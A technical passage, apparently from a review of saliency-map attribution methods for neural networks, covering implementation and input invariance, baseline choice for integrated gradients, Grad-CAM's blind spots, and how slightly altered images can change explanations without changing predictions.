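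Integrated gradients uses a path from the baseline to the input, along which x₁ = 3α, x₂ = α, and both networks output ReLU(2α − 1). The derivatives are 0 until α reaches ½, then 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. For both networks, the score is 3 × ½ = 1.5 for x₁ and 1 × (−½) = −0.5 for x₂.

DeepLIFT's Rescale rule multiplies ratios of changes from the baseline instead of derivatives. In f, the input to the final ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, a ratio of ½. The two inner ReLUs have ratios of 1, so the scores for x₁ and x₂ are 3 × ½ = 1.5 and −1 × ½ = −0.5. In g, the output of the first inner ReLU rises from 0 to 2 while x₁ rises from 0 to 3, a ratio of ⅔. The final ReLU has a ratio of 1, so the scores are 3 × ⅔ = 2 and −1.

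| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

DeepLIFT's scores add up to 1 for both networks, so checking completeness doesn't reveal that the individual scores differ. Gradient times input gives both networks the same scores, even though they add up to 2 instead of 1.

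Derivatives pass because the chain rule gives the derivative of the whole function, which is the same for any arrangement of layers that computes that function. DeepLIFT fails because it uses ratios of finite changes, which can break the chain rule where several signals are combined. The final ReLU of f applies one ratio to the signals from both inputs, while g has already applied a separate ratio to x₁. Sundararajan and colleagues also attribute the failure to the chain rule, but they write it as an inequality for a single chain of quantities, where the intermediate changes cancel and the rule holds.

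Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also gives f and g different scores, but whether it does depends on how it treats biases. If the bias keeps its share of the relevance, the basic rule gives both networks the same scores as gradient times input, (3, −1). If the rule redistributes that share among the inputs, the scores are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g.

The altered backward passes of DeconvNet and guided backpropagation violate the axiom too. Both gave a score of zero to the only input of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5. The same function can also be written as

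$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

In this version the first unit receives a positive signal and passes it on, so both methods give a score of 1.

Black-box methods, including the Shapley-value method SHAP, use only a network's inputs and outputs, so they satisfy implementation invariance automatically, apart from any randomness in their sampling. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP and SmoothGrad among the methods that satisfy the axiom. But satisfying it proves little, since even an edge detector does so by giving the same map for every network, including functionally equivalent ones. Implementation invariance is restrictive only when combined with other axioms, such as completeness and the requirement that an input with no effect on the function gets a score of zero.

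### Networks that agree only on real data

Two networks are functionally equivalent only if their outputs match on every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Networks that agree on all real data can still differ on other inputs, in which case the axiom does not require their maps to match.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives an example in which two forecasting models agree on all possible data but get different attributions. Suppose the second of two measurements always equals the first. The models x₂ and 2x₂ − x₁ then always give the same forecast. But at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives (0, 1) for the first model and (−1, 2) for the second. A more realistic path wouldn't help, because every point on the straight path from the baseline already has x₁ = x₂. The attributions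 differ because each partial derivative describes a change in one measurement alone, which breaks the equality.

The paper tested a general version of this pair with four gradient-based methods and four black-box methods. All eight gave the first measurement different scores in the two models. The scores from integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a sampling version of SHAP, both rose from 0 to 0.20. Black-box methods therefore don't avoid the problem, since they also query the model with combinations of values that never occur.

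The paper treats this as a failure and proposes that models which agree on real data should receive identical attributions. That requirement is too strong for some purposes. For example, two models might give the same outputs while each reads a different one of two thermometers that always agree. The requirement would force their attributions to be identical, yet if one thermometer broke, only the model that reads it would fail. The paper also requires a score of zero for any input that adds nothing once the other inputs are known. Each thermometer's reading determines the other's, so both would get zero and the map would contain no explanation.

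Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *WOMBAT*, a benchmark of networks that detect particular groups of atoms in molecules. They set the weights by hand, so they knew which atoms each network used. Two of the networks detect the same group, a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen atom and a single bond to some other atom. The first has one layer, while the second has six and also passes along signals from neighbouring atoms, though these signals don't change its answer for real molecules. Integrated gradients ranked the group's atoms above all others in every molecule it explained for the first network, but in only 7.60% of molecules for the second.

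The cause is how the networks represent atoms. An atom's type is a list of zeros with a single 1, and integrated gradients replaces that 1 with fractions along the path from the baseline. Real molecules never have these fractional values, but for such inputs the signals from neighbouring atoms change the second network's output. The two networks are therefore different functions along the path, so integrated gradients satisfies the axiom even though it marks atoms that the network doesn't need.

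Matuszek and colleagues designed the six-layer network to produce this result and make no claim about how often it happens in trained networks. But training evaluates a network's outputs only on real examples, so it does not directly favor the version with cleaner attributions.

### Why depth makes gradients noisy

The gradient map satisfies implementation invariance, but architecture still affects it by determining what kind of function a network is likely to compute. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied untrained networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, so its value at one input did not help predict its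 value at the next.

They explain this by counting paths through the network. A derivative is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are active, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so two inputs have similar derivatives only if they activate many of the same paths. Suppose that each input activates half of the units in every layer, and that a quarter of the units are active for both. Then only half of the units that respond to the first input also respond to the second, and each layer halves the proportion of shared paths. After L layers, the correlation between the two derivatives is

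$$\rho_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers.

Residual networks, such as ResNets, have skip connections, and the paths through these are open for every input. In a simple residual network, half of the variance that passes through each layer comes from the skip connection, which both inputs share completely. The other half comes from the ReLUs, which they share only in part. The correlation is then

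$$\rho_{\text{residual}} = \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^L$$

and takes 24 layers to fall to 0.001. Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's values across a batch of examples, slows the decline to roughly 1/√L. For a residual network of 100 layers with batch normalization, Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network also shrinks the contribution of the ReLU branch to a tenth.

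The same pattern appeared in convolutional networks for small colour photographs. With two layers, the gradients for a batch of 256 pictures were visibly related in both the plain and the residual network. With 50 layers, that structure had disappeared in the plain network but was still apparent in the residual one.

This analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network learns. The assumption about shared units also fits two unrelated pictures better than two nearly identical ones, which would activate mostly the same units. So the theorem can't fully explain why Smilkov and colleagues saw the derivative fluctuate sharply when one photograph changed imperceptibly. But it does give a reason to expect noisier gradient maps from deep plain networks than from residual ones. This noise is a property of the function, not an error in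 the map, so correcting the backward pass wouldn't remove it.

### Grad-CAM and the unseen part of the image

Grad-CAM has a different problem, because it applies one averaged weight to every position in a feature map. For example, if a feature map has two positions, with values 4 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and the network's output is twice the top value, then the bottom value has no influence on the output. The derivatives are 2 and 0, which average to 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (4, 3) and the bottom position still gets a score of 3. Removing the bottom position from the network would leave the function unchanged but delete that part of the map, so Grad-CAM also violates implementation invariance.

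In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025) showed that the same thing happens in a realistic classifier. In VGG-16, they permanently set to zero the weights that connect the lower nine of the 14 rows in the last feature maps to the rest of the network. Because the filters in earlier layers overlap, the rows above still pick up some information from the part of the picture those nine rows cover, but the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the picture, can't affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the modified network had the correct class among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the unmodified VGG-16.

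They then made test pictures with two objects of the same class, one of them in the unseen strip. For each method, they divided the size of the map inside the strip by the size of the whole map, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared scores. A correct map would give a ratio of 0.

| Method | Pasted photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
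| ScoreCAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| AblationCAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| XGradCAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| EigenCAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Because of the square root, a uniform map would score about 49%. Grad-CAM therefore makes the strip darker than the rest of the picture, but it still highlights objects there. EigenCAM does slightly worse than a uniform map. HiResCAM avoids the error because it multiplies each position by its own derivative instead of by an average. In the example with two positions, it gives (8, 0).

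Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the effect occurs in a simple untrained network. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM score is positive wherever the picture isn't blank, including in the part the network can't see. Grad-CAM had passed the weight-randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, so that test doesn't detect this fault. Occlusion would detect it, because covering that unseen part never changes the output.

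An ordinary network has no such wall, and its later layers usually make some use of every position. The experiment shows that Grad-CAM can highlight irrelevant regions, but not how often it does so in practice. The risk is greatest when later layers use a feature in one part of the picture and ignore it in another. In the original class activation mapping design, the network averages each feature map, so every position in a map has the same derivative and averaging the derivatives loses no information.

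### Thirteen methods on eight networks

Nishankar and colleagues measured how much map quality varies between architectures. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with seven transformer variants on the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures. One of their measures, the pointing game, checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. A random pixel falls inside the box about 61% of the time.

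| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Gradient map | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
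| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM scored highest or tied for highest on five of the eight networks, but scored lowest on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher derivatives, scored near the top on ResNet-50 but worse than a random pixel on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network and found an average correlation of 0.35 between the rankings, where 1 would mean that the order never changed and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. A method's success on convolutional networks is therefore a poor guide to its success on transformers.

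EfficientViT uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation and mixes information across the whole picture. Its last feature maps were much more even than Swin-B's, and Nishankar and colleagues think this is why Grad-CAM's peak lands away from the object.

The black-box methods could run on all eight networks, but their quality also varied. Occlusion scored between 0.66 and 0.96. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of a picture, was the only method that never scored below 0.80. The black-box methods were also slow, with occlusion taking 11 seconds per picture and LIME about 1.5, compared with 0.03 for Grad-CAM.

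High scores in the pointing game are easy to get, because the box is usually large and central. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total score that fell inside the object's exact outline, for the gradient and Grad-CAM methods only. An evenly spread map would get 0.18. No method exceeded 0.60, and Grad-CAM got only 0.51 to 0.60 on the three transformers where its pointing-game scores were perfect. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the picture, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks. On EfficientViT-B2, VarGrad scored 0.57 and Grad-CAM 0.27.

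Both measures score a map higher for covering the object, whether or not the network relied on it. The benchmark also included two measures of faithfulness, but they were largely inconclusive. One correlates the scores of small groups of pixels with the effect of altering them, and its averages all lay between −0.072 and 0.085 and did not differ significantly between methods. The study therefore shows that methods locate objects differently on different architectures, but not which maps are faithful to the networks. Some of the variation may come from size instead of design, since the networks ranged from about 9 million to 88 million weights.

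### Stability depends on the method as well as the model

The stability of saliency maps varies between models, but it also depends on the software that computes them, so it isn't a property of the model alone, as researchers sometimes imply. In the same benchmark, a slight change to the picture altered Grad-CAM++ maps by an average of 0.19 times the size of the original map for ResNet-50 and 17.18 times for ViT-B/16. For Swin-B, another transformer, the figure was 0.21. A few pictures with extreme values accounted for most of the ViT-B/16 average, but even the median in a repeat run was about 2. For plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the figure was 1.94 with one implementation and 0.27 with another.

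Elangovan and Ting (2026) make the general argument in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, using three convolutional networks that classify chest X-rays. They computed saliency maps before and after fine-tuning, the final stage of training, and measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped. They used only the 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times, so corrected mistakes couldn't explain changes in the maps.

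| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears the most stable with LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that weights each position separately, while DenseNet201 appears the most stable with Grad-CAM++. For COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that anyone making a claim about stability has to name the method, and they want medical device makers to do so when they apply for approval.

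The reversal is less complete than they suggest, since ResNet50V2 came last with both methods. A low overlap also may not be a fault, because fine-tuning changes the weights. If the network could then reach the same diagnosis from different evidence, an accurate map should change. We can't tell from their figures whether this happened or the method is unstable. But each network went through the same fine-tuning whichever method they applied, so the two columns differ only because of the method.

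### How a network computes and what it computes

Someone could object that implementation invariance is the wrong requirement. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result, but a good account of how each program works should describe its own procedure. The networks f and g also work differently. In g, the threshold of 1 applies to x₁ alone, so DeepLIFT subtracts the full 1 from that input's score, giving 3 − 1 = 2. In f, the threshold applies after the network has combined the signals, and DeepLIFT halves both scores. This difference matters to someone who wants to study individual units or edit the weights.

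The objection is right about explanations of mechanisms, but a saliency map is a poor way to describe a mechanism. It scores each pixel but none of the units between input and output, so nobody could work out from the scores (2, −1) where g applies its threshold. Anyone defending a method on these grounds must also show that its maps follow the mechanism. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule largely miss the upper layers, where much of the choice between classes takes place. LRP can give two different answers for the same network, f, depending on how it accounts for the bias. Grad-CAM's scores in the unseen strip correspond to real activity in the last feature maps, but the weights that follow are zero, so that activity plays no part in the classification.

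Most questions people bring to heat maps are about what a network computes. People want to know whether the horse classifier would still output "horse" without the source tag, or whether the X-ray network would change its diagnosis if the marker were different. For every such question, the answer is the same for f and g. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0 in both networks, and setting x₂ to 0 raises it from 1 to 2.

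Engineers also rewrite finished networks without meaning to change their behaviour. For example, they often merge a batch normalization layer into the convolution before it so that the network runs faster. The outputs and the gradient map stay the same apart from rounding, but an LRP map can change. An auditor who compared the LRP maps from before and after the merge might conclude that the network had started using different evidence.

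## Changes that alter the map but not the prediction

Merging two layers changes how a network computes its outputs without changing the outputs. Some changes to the input also seem harmless, such as storing a photograph's pixels on a different scale or adding a little camera noise. If such a change doesn't affect the prediction, it arguably shouldn't affect the explanation either. Many saliency maps fail this requirement, but how much that matters depends on which changes count as irrelevant.

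A change to the input can matter to an explanation even when the output stays the same. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) requires similar maps for any two inputs that produce the same logits, even if a region of the picture is very different. That requirement is too strong. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) outputs 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but x₁ accounts for the whole output in the first case and x₂ in the second, so the maps should differ. The requirement is harder to object to when someone only re-encodes the picture and adjusts the network to match, or when two pictures look the same to people.

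### A constant added to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, studied re-encoding. They proposed an axiom called input invariance, which requires a saliency method to mirror the model's own sensitivity to a transformation of the input. To test it, they added the same constant m to every input and changed the biases in the first layer to compensate. A unit that computed w·x + b gets the new bias b − w·m, so that

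$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

Every later layer receives the same values as before, so the prediction for each picture doesn't change. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case because the two networks are different functions and would give different outputs if they received the same numbers.

Moving the zero point of an input's scale, as in a conversion from kelvin to Celsius, can make the input look irrelevant under gradient times input without changing the prediction. For example, the one-input model f₁(x) = 2x outputs 2 when x = 1. On a new scale where x′ = x − 1, the same input is x′ = 0, and the adjusted model f₂(x′) = 2x′ + 2 still outputs 2. Both models have a gradient of 2, but gradient times input is 1 × 2 = 2 for the first and 0 × 2 = 0 for the second.

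Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on a network for MNIST digits, shifting the pixel range from 0–1 to −1–0. The gradient map and guided backpropagation gave identical maps before and after. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it was averaging. Among the methods that divide up the output, the result depended on the reference point and on the shape of the shift:

| Method | Every pixel shifted by −1 | Shift shaped like a checkered box |
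|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Fails | Fails |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Passes | Fails |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Fails | Fails |
| PatternAttribution | Passes | Passes |

PatternAttribution passes because it learns from the training data how the inputs vary with each unit's output, and a constant shift doesn't affect that variation. Kindermans and colleagues also added a faint hand-drawn cat to every picture and adjusted the biases to compensate. The cat then appeared in the explanation of a digit for every method in the table except PatternAttribution.

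Passing this test is weak evidence that a method works, since guided backpropagation passes even though its maps barely depend on the class. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that Kindermans and colleagues compared the maps only by eye, and measures invariance with a rank correlation instead. This matters little for the gradient, because its two maps are provably equal, but visual comparison doesn't measure how badly the other methods failed.

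*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) repeated the shift on a convolutional network that decides whether squares or circles cover more of a picture. After the shift, the shapes had the value 0 and the background −1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and most versions of LRP then marked mainly the outlines of the shapes and scored their interiors zero. A new network trained from scratch on the shifted pictures produced very similar maps, so the result wasn't an artefact of editing the biases by hand.

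### Moving the baseline with the data

One reply is that the baseline should shift with the data, because it is an input too. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that comparing the black and zero baselines was unfair for this reason. The black baseline consisted of the smallest pixel value in the data, so it moved with the data, while the zero baseline stayed fixed. In the one-input example, shifting the baseline moves it from x = 0 to x′ = −1. The difference to explain is then f₂(0) − f₂(−1) = 2, and integrated gradients again gives a score of 2.

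The same fix works for any number of inputs, because the distance from baseline to input doesn't change and the adjusted network has the same derivatives along the shifted path. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists a more general property, affine scale invariance, which also covers rescaling the inputs, as in converting Fahrenheit to Celsius.

When Tan moved the zero baseline along with a uniform shift, the original map returned. He reports that this did not work for a cross-shaped shift. That is puzzling because the algebra holds for a shift of any shape if the biases cancel it exactly. One possible cause is that a convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position, so the bias can't cancel a shift that varies between pixels.

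The reply largely answers the criticism that integrated gradients is unreliable. The two maps differ because they compare the input with different baselines. Even the correct answer in the squares-and-circles experiment depended on the baseline, since the researchers computed it from an all-zero picture before the shift and from a picture of −1s afterwards. But the reply doesn't help people who use zero out of habit, and it doesn't apply to gradient times input, which has no adjustable baseline.

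It also doesn't tell anyone which baseline to choose. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022) argues that attribution is ill-defined without one, even for very simple models, because the baseline is part of the question being asked, not part of the model. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a model that has learned that low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level were 0, integrated gradients with a zero baseline would give blood sugar no importance, even though that level would be fatal.

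Choosing another constant baseline only moves this blind spot. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) proves this for every method that multiplies by the distance from the baseline. Using a blurred copy of the picture as the baseline avoids a fixed blind colour, but favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many training examples used as baselines, so it also avoids a single blind value, and its baselines shift with the data. But the user then has to choose a distribution instead of a single baseline, and values close to the typical ones still tend to get low scores.

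Sometimes the field of study suggests a baseline. *FRInGe* (2026) describes work in particle physics in which averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a zero baseline. For weather, Higgs and colleagues suggest the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another member of a forecast ensemble. They also warn that an average state may never occur.

Tan proposes a general rule that the baseline should be the input for which the network's class probabilities are most even. On MNIST, the best uniform grey baseline tended to lie near this point, and it moved when he shifted the data. However, he had no correct maps for MNIST, so he scored each baseline by its agreement with a combination of other saliency methods. The rule also needn't pick out a single image, because making ten logits equal imposes only nine conditions on 784 pixels. If any image satisfies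 them, a great many others probably do too.

The choice of baseline can change which method appears to be best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) used 500 ImageNet pictures to score how well maps ranked pixels by their effect on the output. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with an average colour and 0.304 with a blurred picture. A competing method, GIG, scored 0.254 with a zero baseline, which was better than integrated gradients with the same baseline but worse than integrated gradients with the blurred one. The paper's own method varied much less, between 0.314 and 0.345, but its maps still depend on the baseline, so readers need to know which one was used.

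### Pictures that look the same

Re-encoding requires editing the network. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) instead changed the picture, so slightly that people could not see the difference. They tested the gradient map, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on 512 ImageNet pictures that the network classified correctly. The predicted class never changed, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

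Even randomly moving each pixel value up or down by 8 left, on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the map didn't change much, though, so a viewer would notice less change than this figure suggests. Changes designed to disturb the map were far more effective. In a picture of a trailer truck, they made all three methods highlight a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb.

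Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that the new map could be almost anything. In one example, the map for a photograph of a dog came to match the map for a photograph of a cat, and in another, the map displayed a sentence saying it had been manipulated. They tested six methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule, on 100 pictures each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the output vector was around 0.001. They found similar effects in three other network architectures.

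The result for guided backpropagation is especially damaging because the map changed here while the prediction stayed the same, whereas in Nie and colleagues' panda example the map hardly changed even though the prediction did. So whether the map changes is not good evidence of whether the prediction has changed.

Sarpong and Commey say these two papers also cover Grad-CAM, but neither paper's main experiments include it, so the results don't show how easily someone could replace a Grad-CAM map.

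### How the slope can turn while the output stays still

A small change to the input can leave a function's value the same but greatly change the direction of its gradient. Take f = max(x₁, x₂), which a network can compute as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1.01, 1) the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (1, 0), so only x₁ appears to matter. At (1, 1.01) the output is again 1.01, but the gradient is (0, 1). Moving each input by 0.01 has switched the saliency map from x₁ to x₂.

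Integrated gradients doesn't help here. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1.01, 1), x₁ is always the larger input, so the scores are (1.01, 0). For the other point, they are (0, 1.01).

The points where this function equals 1.01 form an L-shaped line. The gradient is always at right angles to this line, so it turns by 90 degrees at the corner. A ReLU network for images has a vast number of such corners in a space with many thousands of dimensions, so small steps in many directions can turn the gradient. For 1,000 small colour pictures, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the direction that changed the map fastest with the direction that changed the class score fastest. The two were often close to perpendicular, which explains how the map can change without affecting the prediction.

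They also analyse a model with a single weighted sum, S = g(w·x), and show that many tiny changes can add up to a large relative change in its gradient. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses a similar model to show that stability depends on the size of the weights and the curvature of g. But the gradient of this model is g′(w·x)w, which always points along w, so small changes to the input can make the whole map brighter or darker but can't move importance from one pixel to another. Importance can move between pixels only if the network combines several units, as max(x₁, x₂) does.

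Dombrowski and colleagues turned the geometric picture into a bound. They replaced the ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that rounds off the corner:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta t}\big)$$

A large β gives a sharp bend close to the ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle one. Let h be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and p₀ be two nearby inputs with the same output. Provided the gradient doesn't become too small between them,

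$$\lVert h(p)-h(p_0)\rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,p_0) \;\le\; \beta\, C\; d(p,p_0)$$

Here λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface on which the output is constant, d is the distance between the inputs along that surface, and C depends on the network's weights. If the surface bends gently, the map can't change much over a short distance. As β grows and softplus approaches the ReLU, the bound grows without limit and no longer restricts how much the map can change. Because this is an upper bound, high curvature makes a large change possible but doesn't prove that one occurs.

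The suggested remedy, β-smoothing, is to compute the map from a softplus copy of the network while leaving the original network to make the predictions. For max(x₁, x₂), the gradients become:

| Function in place of the bend | Gradient at (1.01, 1) | Gradient at (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (0.73, 0.27) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
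| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) |

Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering β restored the original maps for pictures they had altered. Smoothed maps were much harder, though not impossible, to manipulate directly. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, and they prove that for a one-layer network it approaches β-smoothing as the number of noisy copies grows. β-smoothing needs less computation because it takes only one backward pass.

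However, the map now describes a different network. With β = 1, the smoothed version of max(x₁, x₂) outputs about 1.70 at (1.01, 1) instead of 1.01. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that at small β, gradient maps start to resemble those from guided backpropagation and LRP. Because guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule reveal so little about the class, this resemblance is a reason to be wary of heavy smoothing.

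### Whether an unstable map is a wrong map

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge their results don't show that the gradient map is broken. It correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original picture and the altered one, and that sensitivity has changed. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) makes the point in general terms. A correct explanation of an unstable model has to be unstable, and a method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly stable but tell us nothing.

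This defence works for the gradient map as a measure of sensitivity, but not for guided backpropagation or the z⁺ rule. It also doesn't help a doctor who sees two indistinguishable scans with the same diagnosis but different regions highlighted. The doctor wants to know which tissue the diagnosis depended on, and even an exact gradient doesn't measure that. For example, the gradient of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.01, 1) puts all the importance on x₁, but removing x₁ lowers the output by only 0.01.

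*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) concludes that how stable a map should be depends on its purpose. Someone debugging a model may want the map to include the model's erratic reactions to noise, whereas someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs it to show the parts of the input that the model uses consistently. The paper also found that black-box methods were mostly even less stable than gradient methods, so avoiding gradients isn't enough to make explanations stable.

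Smoothing can make a saliency map more or less faithful, depending on the size of the input changes that the map is supposed to predict. Two theorems that appear to conflict can therefore both be true. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, smoothing makes an explanation both more stable and more faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more stable. For changes smaller than 0.01 to either input of max(x₁, x₂) at (1.01, 1), the gradient (1, 0) predicts the output exactly and the smoothed scores (0.5, 0.5) do not. For changes of 0.5 to one input, the gradient can be wrong by 0.49, while the smoothed scores are never wrong by more than 0.25. Smoothing therefore makes the map less accurate for tiny changes but better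 at describing larger ones, which are usually closer to what people want to know.

*On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness* (Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason not to treat instability as a fault. It suggests that a network may have several internal routes to the same answer and switch between them when the picture changes slightly. An unstable map could then be a sign of a robust model. This is possible, but the short paper offers more argument than demonstration. To support it for a particular picture, one would have to show that the network had begun to rely on the newly highlighted region, for example by deleting the truck and the cloud one at a time.

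*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more favourable to stability and argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. Stability may help rule out maps that depend on incidental details of a single image, but it can't establish on its own that a map is faithful, as the example of a constant map shows.

Recent measurements also suggest that stability and faithfulness are separate. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a weighting scheme to integrated gradients and tests it on eleven networks. On average, its maps were about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method but scored about the same on faithfulness measures based on pixel ranking. The paper divides the change in a map into a part due to the weights and a part due to the model's own response. Adjusting the scheme tightens the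 bound only on the first part.

The remaining option is to make the model more stable. Tan and Tian prove that a model's stability determines the stability of its explanations, so a robust model yields robust explanations without extra work. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* takes this approach by training networks on deliberately perturbed pictures and smoothing their internal feature maps. This is useful to someone building a new classifier, but not to an auditor who has to explain an existing one and can't replace it.

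## Explanations as testable claims about input and output

An auditor who can't retrain a classifier can still edit a picture and see how the output changes. Researchers settled the horse, X-ray and steering cases this way, after getting the idea from a saliency map. The argument for black-box explanation is that the result of such an edit should be the explanation itself, rather than a check on a map.

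The argument is that an explanation should be a claim about the model that could be false, and most backward rules provide no such claim. A claim about how the output responds to edited inputs could be false, and people can check it. It also has the same meaning for every architecture, and checking it takes only query access, the ability to submit inputs and read outputs.

### The premises and the objections to them

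A result can support an explanation only if some other result could have contradicted it. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, recall a related idea from the philosophy of science, Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 claim that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. A familiar objection is that a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Likewise, the rule "pictures with a source tag get the label horse" could hold merely because the tagged pictures all contain horses. Experiments can answer this objection. Pushing a barometer's needle down doesn't bring a storm, but pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari did change the classifier's answer.

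Other philosophers think explaining something means finding the mechanism behind it. Rahman and colleagues cite Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who took this view of the life sciences in 2005. But a claim about a mechanism, such as "this unit detects wheels", can also be false. So the demand for testable claims rules out only explanations with no testable content, and doesn't favour black-box methods over the study of a network's internals.

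Critics of backward rules argue that their scores can't be tested against the model's input and output. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, complain that most attribution methods don't start from a definition of what makes a region important. Suppose the z⁺ rule gives a pixel a relevance of 0.3. The rule makes the relevance scores add up to the class score, so checking the sum tests only the arithmetic. No experiment on the model could show that the pixel should have received 0.2 instead. The gradient map is an exception. A derivative of 0.3 predicts that raising the pixel by 0.001 will raise the class score by about 0.0003, and we can test this by running the model on the changed input.

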